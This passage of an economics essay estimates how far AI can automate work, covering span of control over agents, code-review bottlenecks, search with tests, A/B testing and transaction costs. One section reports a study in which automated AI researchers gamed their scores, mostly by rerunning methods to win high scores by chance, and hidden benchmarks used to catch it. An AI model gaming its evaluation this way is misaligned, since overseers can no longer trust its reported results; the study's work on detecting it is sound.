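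Demirer and colleagues compared their predictions with data on which work tasks people already use AI for. Steps that people give to AI come in unbroken runs much more often than chance would produce. People are more likely to give the same kind of step to AI in workflows where they also give it the neighboring steps. Among workflows with equal shares of steps that AI could do, those where these steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them. For many occupations, the team had to rely on a language model for the order of the tasks, but it found the same pattern in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. The data fit the theory but don't prove it, because neighboring steps may be alike in ways that nobody measured.

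*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that the qualities of the steps in making a product multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole. The economist Michael Kremer used the name "O-ring" for this kind of production in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, and AI takes over two of them at the same quality. The worker can then spend twice as long on each remaining task. If that makes each one 20% better, the product becomes 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, times as good.

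Automating one task therefore changes how profitable it is to automate the next, and firms may have to adopt AI for several tasks at once or for none. A worker's income can also rise, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the risk of automation task by task overstates how many workers AI would displace. Better quality doesn't raise the growth estimate above the earlier ceilings, though, because those already assume that freed workers move to the remaining tasks, and an hour spent improving one product can't also be spent making another.

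### Work that resists splitting

One obstacle, as the crowd teams found, is that goals change as people learn more. Another is tacit context, which people know but have not written down. The product manager can record what the engineer said in Tuesday's meeting, and AI can read the transcript. But she is much less likely to write down that the engineer always sounds confident before missing a deadline, or that the sales director can't stand him. She may not notice that she relies on such knowledge until somebody else makes the decision without it.

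Errors can also arise between pieces. Suppose the storage program for the settings page records that a customer in Sydney wants her summary at eight in the morning, Sydney time, but the email program reads the entry as London time. Both programs pass their own tests, and the email arrives in the evening. Ten pieces form 45 pairs that could clash, and a hundred form 4,950. Good interfaces limit how many pairs interact, but somebody has to foresee what could go wrong between those that do.

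Even the Bun port's million checks missed at least 19 errors. In one, the translation kept a temporary value in the part that stores long file names, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests never needed more than that, but some users' projects did. Sumner's team has fixed those 19 errors. Users expose such errors in software within weeks, but similar errors in a reorganized hospital or a merged company might take years to appear.

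Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be split, or can be split only at impractical cost. Experiments so far suggest that carrying out a project splits well into short tasks when there are a full specification and independent tests, but that deciding what to make is hard to split.

The product manager would benefit mainly from handing over the seven hours of quick tasks that AI couldn't do because it lacked context. With her customers' histories and transcripts of her meetings, AI could take over up to 22 of her 40 hours, and she could run 2.2 products instead of 1.6. Splitting her other 18 hours of talks and decisions into shorter tasks wouldn't make their results appear any sooner.

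Recovering all the ordinary digital work that the middle estimate left out would raise the automated share of the economy from 30% to 40%, but reorganizing projects can recover only the part that depends on context. Specialist work that tests can check, such as the Bun port, would add a little more. A reasonable guess is 35%, which at σ = 0.5 raises the ceiling on output from 2.0 to 2.4 times. The time people spend writing specifications and overseeing the pieces would reduce that gain.

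## Counting how many AI agents one person can direct

The product manager has to tell AI what she wants and check what comes back, so every piece of work it does for her takes some of her attention. If directing AI took a tenth as long as the 15 hours of work it does for her, each product would need 26.5 hours of her week, and she could run 1.5 products instead of 1.6. If it took a third as long, she could run 1.3. Her *span of control*, the number of workers or agents she can direct, limits what short-task AI can add.

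### Running time and attention

Robotics researchers worked out the basic calculation about twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can operate at once the *fan-out*:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{N+I}{I}=\frac{N}{I}+1$$

*N* is how long a robot works acceptably while its operator ignores it, and *I* is how long the operator must then attend to it. An agent that runs for 60 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention gives a fan-out of 11, because its operator can attend to ten others while it runs.

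Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea by having eight people race to find ten targets in a maze, each with 18 simulated robots. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept about 1.5 of them busy on average. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 busy, and 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. The attention each robot needed per command, calculated from the number of robots kept busy and how long each ran between commands, was about the same for simple and more capable robots. Almost all of the gain came from robots running longer between commands.

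The researchers had first tried to measure how long a robot could run without a user by giving it a random goal and waiting for it to get stuck. This overestimated how long robots ran alone in practice, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end or didn't trust the robot. Laboratory measures of how long an AI agent can work alone may be too high for the same reason.

A long run isn't valuable in itself, either. When Olsen and Wood made the simplest robots three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9 because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. Similarly, if an AI agent did its hour of work in six minutes, fan-out would drop from 11 to 2, but its operator would still get through ten assignments an hour. A more useful measure is how many hours of work, at a human pace, AI does for each hour of human attention, which in the example is 10 at either speed.

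### Waiting lines and missed problems

A fan-out of 11 assumes that agents finish one after another in perfect rotation. In practice, several finish at once and then none for a while. Queueing theory gives the effect if running times and attention times vary randomly around averages of 60 and 6 minutes (with exponential distributions, the usual textbook choice):

| Agents | Share of the operator's time taken | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
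|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 3 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 7 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 13 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 27 minutes | 9.6 |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies showing that operators perform much worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is about eight agents.

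Switching between agents also takes time. The operator has to notice which agent needs attention, remember what it was doing, decide what to tell it and give the instruction. If remembering adds four minutes to each interaction, the fan-out falls from 11 to 7.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the attention time in the formula and applied it to a simulation in which people supervised four military drones. This lowered their estimates of how many drones one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice when a drone needed them. The estimate fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and people only handled exceptions. These cuts would reduce 11 agents to between four and seven. The larger cut is probably too pessimistic for office work, because delay is more dangerous for a drone in combat than for a coding agent, which sits idle. Human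 managers typically have five to fifteen direct reports, which is about the same range.

### Reading the output or testing it

The people in the maze experiment never had to read anything the robots produced. Most work that AI does in an office leaves something to check, and longer runs leave more of it. Suppose an agent needs *a* minutes of attention per run regardless of length, plus *b* minutes for each minute it has worked. After a run of *T* minutes, the fan-out is

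$$\frac{T}{a+bT}+1$$

As runs get longer, this number approaches a maximum of 1/*b* + 1. The table starts from the same hour-long run with six minutes of attention and varies how much of that attention grows with run length.

| Unattended run | All attention is reading | Two minutes fixed, the rest reading | Tests replace reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 hours | 11 | 13 | 21 |
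| 8 hours | 11 | 15 | 81 |
| 40 hours | 11 | 16 | 401 |

If people have to read everything, an agent that can work alone for a week is no easier to supervise than one that works for an hour. If a test takes over the reading, the span grows almost in proportion to the length of the run. (Tests also let AI try many solutions with nobody watching.)

In the hypothetical, people can quickly find out whether short-task AI has done a job well, but checking many jobs can still take a lot of their time. A manager who can judge a set of slides in ten minutes would need two working days to judge a hundred sets. Software is a favorable case because a compiler can check a hundred programs without her, but much of the automated writing and analysis has no equivalent test.

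Setting up a test can also take more attention than it saves. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing those instructions takes so long that the operator ends up with less free time than before.

### Passing up only the hard problems

Companies have long dealt with limited attention by having managers look only at what their staff can't handle. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modeled this as a *knowledge hierarchy*, in which workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to somebody who knows more. If each worker gets one problem an hour, passes up a fraction *q* of them, and each of those takes *h* hours of the manager's time, the manager can support 1/(*qh*) workers. For example, if workers pass up one problem in five and each takes the manager 15 minutes, the manager can support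 20 workers.

In this model, a manager can support more workers when they are more capable. If they passed one problem in ten up to her, she could support 40. But this requires workers to know when they can't solve a problem, and AI can be wrong without showing any doubt. If the manager also has to spend six minutes checking every answer, she can support fewer than seven agents when one problem in five needs her, and only eight when one in ten does. Making AI more capable would then barely increase the number she could support until she could trust it to flag its own failures.

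Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended Garicano's model with AI agents that can either do the routine work or help people with hard problems. They find that AI with limited knowledge pushes people out of routine work and into handling exceptions, and that autonomous AI mainly benefits the people who know most. Automating only short tasks resembles the case of AI with limited knowledge, except that people keep the problems with slow feedback, whether or not those require more knowledge.

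### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort must grow in proportion to the size of a project as long as some of it is new to the AI. In the model, a project consists of *E* small decisions, and human effort is

$$H=(\nu+c_v+c_c+c_d)\,E$$

The term ν is the share of decisions a person must specify because AI can't predict them. The other terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting errors and dividing up the work. Better AI reduces these numbers, but a project twice as large still needs twice the effort.

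Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this proportionality, so the simulations are not evidence for it, even though they reproduce it almost exactly. The paper also lists studies of AI-assisted programming that fit the model, but none measures how human effort changes with project size.

If human effort grows in proportion to the work AI does, one person can direct only a limited number of agents, but that number could still be large. In one simulation, a person puts in 1.05 units of effort per decision when AI infers nothing about what they want, and 0.06 units when it correctly infers 99%. That would let one person direct about 17 times as much work.

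Several of the assumptions fail in cases that matter here:

- **Each decision needs its own instruction.** One instruction can settle thousands of decisions. The three-hour discussion behind the Bun translation guide covered 1,448 files.
- **Checking means inspecting the output.** Tests can make the human cost of checking nearly constant, as Liang notes, but a person still has to specify whatever AI can't predict.
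- **AI doesn't learn during the project.** If it did, it would need fewer instructions as it went along, and effort could grow much more slowly than the project. Liang knew of no system that did this in March 2026.
- **People know what they want at the start.** When they discover it along the way, as the crowd-work designers did, they have to stay involved throughout, which strengthens Liang's conclusion.

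The Bun port gives a rough idea of how far the first two exceptions can go. If Sumner spent about 100 hours overseeing it, and if three engineers would have needed a year, he directed about 60 hours of engineering for each hour he spent. The novelty bottleneck better describes work like the product manager's specifications, where every feature raises new questions that no test can answer.

### A company that doubled its output

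Companies have now run into the review limit. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are bundles of code changes that developers submit for others to check before they join the product. It put no limit on spending for AI tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

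The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's effect is a gain of 46%. It comes from comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracting the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, but they probably attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time, and the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

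Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company responded mainly by having AI review the code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
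| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests but commented on hardly more than before. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, its total output could have grown about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

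Dropping that requirement did no visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written code did not lead to more bug fixes within two weeks. But these are short-term measures, and He and colleagues point out that they miss problems such as code that becomes hard to maintain. It will take longer to find out whether people can safely stop reading most of the code.

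Public projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. For accounts classed as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

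### From more code to more software

Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and delivering a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, adopters wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

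Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. That is just below the range of 0.3 to 0.5 used so far, and it would lower the ceiling on output for a 30% automated share from 2.0 times to 1.6 times. But their calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Companies can move people from writing code to reviewing and releasing it, so more of the gain should reach final output over time.

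The release figure may also understate what the newest tools can do. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents cannot publish software themselves. But more releases need not mean more value. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people need more time to find them.

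### From a span to a limit on AI labor

About 160 million people in the United States have jobs. If each directed 11 agents all day, they could keep about 1.8 billion agents working, but nobody would have time for the work that AI can't do. The number of agents they can usefully direct depends on how they divide their hours between directing AI and doing other work.

Suppose that computing is free, so an hour of short-task work costs only the attention it needs. If AI does *m* hours of work per hour of attention, that cost is 1/*m* of an hour. In the task model, output then rises by a factor of

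$$\left(1-\alpha+\alpha\,m^{-(1-\sigma)}\right)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The next table sets σ at 0.5 and assumes people divide their time optimally. The value of 10 comes from the hour-long run with six minutes of attention, and 60 comes from the Bun port. The lowest value, 3, is about what remains of the 10 after the largest cut Cummings and Mitchell found.

| Hours of AI work per hour of attention | Time spent directing AI, middle share (30%) | AI labor per 100 workers, middle share | Gain in output, middle share | Gain in output, high share (60%) |
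|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60 full-time workers | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 12% | 120 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 5% | 310 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| No attention needed | 0% | No limit | 2.0 | 6.3 |

If people got 10 hours of AI work from each hour of their attention, the country could use the equivalent of about 190 million full-time AI workers at the middle share. Raising the 10 hours to 60 would add far more AI labor than output, because short tasks would already be plentiful. At the high share, the same improvement would raise the gain from 2.9 times to 4.4 times, so checking AI's work with tests instead of reading it matters most if AI can do a large part of the economy's work. Much of the work included only in the high share is subject to professional standards or legal rules, which often require a person to check it.

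## Replacing judgment with many cheap trials

A test that lets people skip reading AI's work can also let them skip some decisions. The product manager decides what a feature should do, and nobody can tell whether she decided well until after the launch. If AI built 50 versions of the settings page and customers' behavior showed which one worked best, she wouldn't need to predict the winner. Testing many versions this way could turn some decisions with slow feedback into short tasks. How many depends on how much better the best options are than the typical ones, and on whether a test can identify them.

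### What extra tries buy

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and one try's failure tells us nothing about the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An AI with a 1% chance per try needs 69 tries to match an expert who succeeds half the time. The AI is cheaper if each try, including its test, costs less than 1/69 of what the expert charges.

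Often the options vary in quality rather than simply succeeding or failing, and only the best one matters. The table shows the typical value of the best of *n* options when the average option is worth 100. In the middle column, values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. In the last column, they follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern used earlier for long tasks, with an index of 1.5, so a few options are far better than the rest.

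| Options tried | Best option, bell curve | Best option, a few far better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 130 | 380 |
| 100 | 149 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 164 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 176 | 37,000 |

When the options' values follow a bell curve, the first ten tries raise the best value found by nearly as much as the next thousand. In the last column, every tenfold increase in tries makes the best option roughly four to five times as valuable, and someone who picks one sensible option by judgment misses nearly all of the possible gain.

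### When most of what passes is bad

The table assumes that somebody can recognize the best option. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a test passes every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it passes the good one and about ten bad ones, so only about 9% of those that pass are good. Testing 100,000 ideas doesn't raise that share, because about 100 good ideas and 1,000 bad ones pass.

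| Share of ideas that are good | Test passes 5% of bad ideas | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% of passes are good | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 91% |

A search therefore needs a test that passes bad ideas much less often than good ideas occur. This is a particular problem for AI, because a system that produces ideas easily and with little selection also lowers the share that are good. Adding a second test whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would raise the 9% to 91%. Repeating the same test doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes every time.

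### Searching with a strict test

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The system then keeps the best programs and repeats the process.

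The formula above understates what these tries can achieve because they build on one another. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and each has a 1% chance of turning up in any one try. Finding all ten in the same try would take about 10²⁰ tries. But if the evaluator gives a higher score for each improvement and the system keeps what it has found, about 1,000 tries are enough.

According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to data-center scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code. A computer can measure the result in all of these. The method also does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

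People still have to write the evaluator, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions. They no longer had to find the solutions themselves, but they still needed judgment to define what counted as one.

Mathematical proofs can be tested even more strictly. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used Lean to measure how often AI solves important open problems. Bloom, who runs a website cataloging the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each had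 one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra also settled a third in that run, but it didn't count because it cost $405.

At a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for such an important result. Astra's 66 failures did no harm because nobody had to read them.

Further attempts with larger budgets showed the limits of repetition. Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

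| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. About 7% of all 192 attempts succeeded. If every problem had been equally hard, that rate would have produced about 13 solved problems, not five. Some problems were within the model's reach and most were not, so repetition helped only with a few in between. The 192 attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI had found something similar with the much weaker GPT-5, concluding after 32 runs on another set of problems that 100 more would not produce many new solutions.

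A better model can move the boundary quickly, however. By October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The failure rate of OpenAI's searches is unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI admitted when it announced ten earlier results that it had tried other major problems without success, but it didn't say how many.

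Even this test can take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof, found by an OpenAI model, that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Someone also has to pose the problem first. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures solving problems but not finding them, which is the harder part of much of mathematics.

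### Searching with a weaker test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on a search whose test was useful but imperfect. The aim was to rid AI models of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. Public benchmarks exist for all ten.

Each automated researcher was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. It read earlier work, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. Five worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. A separate program did the scoring, and the automated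 researchers never saw the test questions.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Twenty-eight human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus about 75 hours of chip time, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

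The comparison favors the AI because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. Each of the AI's results is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. A typical benchmark in the study had about 200 questions. If a model gets half of them right, chance moves its score by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the best of 150 equally good methods could look 9 points better than it is.

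Some of the automated researchers exploited this. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and one of these reruns reached the top three for its problem. The team did not report any method that came from cheating.

The main safeguard was an extra benchmark for each problem, hidden from the automated researchers. The leading methods beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When the automated researchers optimized for only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over, so several imperfect tests were much harder to game than one.

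The team also rejected methods that made a model noticeably less capable. Even so, all ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the check used too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A search tends to favor methods whose flaws the test misses, so this is the part of the result I would trust least outside the laboratory.

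### Letting customers choose

Online companies have tested ideas on their customers for years. In an *A/B test*, a website shows one version of a page to a random group of visitors and another version to the rest, then compares what the two groups do. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) examined about 1,505 such experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The value of the ideas was even more unequal than a bell curve with a few outliers would suggest, and the estimated index lay between 1 and 2, like the 1.5 in the last column of the first table. A later version found that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, according to the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*.

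When a few ideas matter this much, a company should test more of them with fewer users each, because a huge success shows up even in a small test. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that Bing could run 20% more experiments by not screening out ideas beforehand. In effect, they recommended replacing some of the staff's judgment with experiments.

"Small" is relative, though, since an average Bing test had about 20 million users. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55%. On three websites with about two to three million users each, the gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none clearly different from zero. They also note that typically only about 10% of ideas work at companies that run many tests. At that success rate, a standard test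 of 1,000 ideas passes 80 of the 100 good ones and about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so 22% of the apparent successes are false.

The number of visitors also limits how many versions a company can test. To detect a 2% improvement in a click rate of about 7%, a company needs roughly 516,000 users for each version. If the product manager's website has 100,000 visitors a month, testing her 50 settings pages for improvements that small would take 21 years, however quickly AI could build them. If she looked only for improvements of 20% or more, she would need a hundredth as many visitors and could finish in under three months. She should still expect about one false winner, so she would have to test the best pages again.

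*Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,000 start-ups from 2015 to 2018. Those that adopted A/B testing had about 11% more page views afterward and introduced new products at a 9% to 18% higher rate. In the published version, the improvement in performance is 30% or more. Firms chose whether to adopt the tools, so the adopters may have been more ambitious firms that were growing faster anyway. Start-ups whose managers knew their product category well gained the most, which suggests that testing made good judgment more valuable. AI that supplied the ideas might weaken those managers' advantage, but the data predate such AI.

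### Early signals for late results

The product manager can measure clicks within seconds, but she wants to know whether customers will still be paying in two years. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to estimate long-run effects from short-run data, which they call a *surrogate index*. The manager would first use past customers' records to work out how their behavior in the first month, such as logins, settings changed and complaints, predicts whether they stay for two years. She would then run a month-long experiment, use that relationship to predict retention in the treatment and control groups, and treat the difference as an estimate of the long-run effect.

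This works only if the change affects long-run results entirely through the early behavior she measures, and if that behavior still predicts those results as it did before. For example, a steep discount might fill the first month with active customers who all leave when it ends. The discount would score well on her index because, in the past, active customers tended to be interested in the product.

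Search loses most of its benefit when early scores predict final results poorly. If early scores and final results both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the option with the best early score is on average only ρ times as far above the mean as the truly best option. At a correlation of 0.5, choosing by early score takes nearly 600 options to do as well as choosing by final result among ten. At 0.2, it would take tens of trillions. It is therefore usually better to spend money on making early scores more predictive than on more tries.

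### Deciding whether search can replace judgment

Four questions cover most of what went right and wrong in these cases:

1. Is there a cheap and honest test? Estimate what share of the ideas are good and how often the test would pass a bad one. If the second number isn't well below the first, add a test that makes different mistakes, and keep it hidden from whatever produces the ideas.
2. Can trials run side by side? Count what each one uses up, such as computing time, visitors or laboratory space. A company can try 1,000 programs at once but can't merge with ten rivals to see which merger works.
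3. Is failure harmless? If 1% of tries succeed, each success has to pay for 99 failures. That is easy when a failure is a discarded proof, but hard when it is a badly staffed hospital ward.
4. Does the early signal predict the late one? Check against past cases where both are known, and check again after the search, because a search favors options that score well for the wrong reasons.

The answers for some of the decisions discussed so far look roughly like this:

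| Decision | Cheap, honest test | Side by side | Failure harmless | Early signal predicts late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proving a stated conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a valid proof stays valid |
| Curing an AI model of a known fault | Partly | Yes | Yes, before release | Partly |
| Designing a page for a large website | Yes | As far as traffic allows | Mostly | Partly |
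| Choosing which customers to pursue | No | A few at a time | No | Weakly |
| Merging two companies | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in the first column sometimes means only that nobody has built the test yet. Engineers with a good simulator can try thousands of designs without building any of them. Strategy is harder to move up the table because competitors react and each company has only one history to learn from.

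For the product manager, search could help with the two hours a week she spends deciding what features should do. If it took over one of those hours, AI could do 23 of her 40 hours instead of 22, and she could run about 2.4 products instead of 2.2. If every job gained an hour in 40, the automated share would rise from 35% to 37.5%, and the ceiling on output at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2.4 to 2.6 times. An hour per job is probably too generous for the economy as a whole, since few jobs have either a proof checker or many visitors to test ideas on.

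## Estimating how far AI lowers the cost of coordination

Of the 17 hours a week that the product manager would still spend on each product, 11 go to talks with engineers and salespeople. But much of what people do in those talks is quick, such as reporting what they have finished, asking for a date, suggesting a compromise or promising to write something down. Coordination between companies also consists largely of messages, searches, price quotes and draft contracts. If short-task AI could do all this, it would reduce the work that limits how much it can add to the economy.

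### Why firms exist and contracts cost money

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so good at organizing work. The product manager's company could hire a new freelancer for every settings page, but each time it would have to find candidates, bargain, write a contract and check that the freelancer kept to it. Economists call the costs of these steps *transaction costs*. Employing an engineer replaces dozens of contracts with one, and a manager can then assign work as it comes up. Managing people also has costs, so in Coase's account a firm grows until organizing one more piece of work inside it costs as much as buying that work outside. AI could make both buying and managing cheaper, so firms might shrink or grow.

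The economist Oliver Williamson explained why some contracts cost far more than others. No contract can cover every circumstance, and some people exploit the gaps. The risk is greatest when one side must invest in something of little use to anyone else. Suppose a supplier spends $1 million on software that works only with one customer's systems, and expects to sell it for $1.3 million. If nobody else would pay more than $200,000, the customer can wait until the software is ready and then offer $300,000. Economists call this a *hold-up*. A supplier who expects one will refuse the job or demand expensive safeguards. Using AI to draft the contract in a minute wouldn't remove the customer's incentive to break it.

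### How coordination limits specialization

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the division of labor is more often limited by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, which Adam Smith thought set the limit. Any large city has many pediatricians with much the same skills. Each could learn more by treating a single disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists. Specialization stops where the gain from adding one more specialist equals the extra cost of coordination, which includes shirking, hold-ups and misunderstandings.

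In a simplified version of their model, net output per person in a team of *n* specialists is

$$y = B\,n^{\theta}-\lambda\,n^{\beta}$$

*B* stands for knowledge and technology, θ for how much specialization helps, λ for the cost of coordination and β for how fast that cost grows with the team. When the team has its best size, coordination takes a share *s* = θ/β of gross output. It follows that if λ falls by a fraction *r*, net output rises by a factor of

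$$(1-r)^{-\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

For example, let *B* be 1, θ 0.4, β 1 and λ 0.04. The best team has 46 people, and each produces 2.8 units. If λ halves, the best team grows to 147 people, and each produces 4.4 units, 59% more than before. Coordination still takes 40% of gross output, because the larger team has more specialists to coordinate, so people may spend as much time in meetings as before.

### Half of the economy

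Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, made the best-known estimate of how much the United States spends on transactions. They define a house buyer's transaction costs as everything the purchase costs that the seller doesn't receive, such as legal fees and weekends spent looking at houses. No statistics cover the time spent looking, so they measured only the services people pay for.

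They counted all the resources that trade, finance, insurance and real estate used, which came to about 30% of national output in 1970. In other industries they counted only the wages of people who mainly buy, sell, supervise or process information, which added 10%. Government added another 14%.

| Share of US national output | 1870 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Private transaction services | 22% | 41% |
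| Government transaction services | 4% | 14% |
| Total | 26% | 55% |

The total depends on some debatable choices. Wallis and North count defense as protection of property rights, and a narrower treatment of government reduces the 1970 total to 47%. Part of the rise since 1870 reflects work that households and owners had previously done unpaid. But Wallis and North think most of it came from more trade between strangers, larger firms and a larger role for government. The country spent a growing share of its income on coordination over a century in which the telegraph and telephone made messages far cheaper.

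### The case for large savings

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs, because many of these costs come from human labor. An agent can ask hundreds of sellers for quotes at once, read every review and keep tracking an order after the buyer has stopped checking on it. Searches that nobody now attempts could also become worthwhile. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already pay intermediaries, as in real estate and recruitment. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, says AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

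Shahidi and colleagues cite some evidence from real hiring. In one study, job seekers did better after being interviewed by AI than by a human employer. In another, algorithmic help with application essays raised hiring rates significantly. In both cases AI did one step of a transaction between people.

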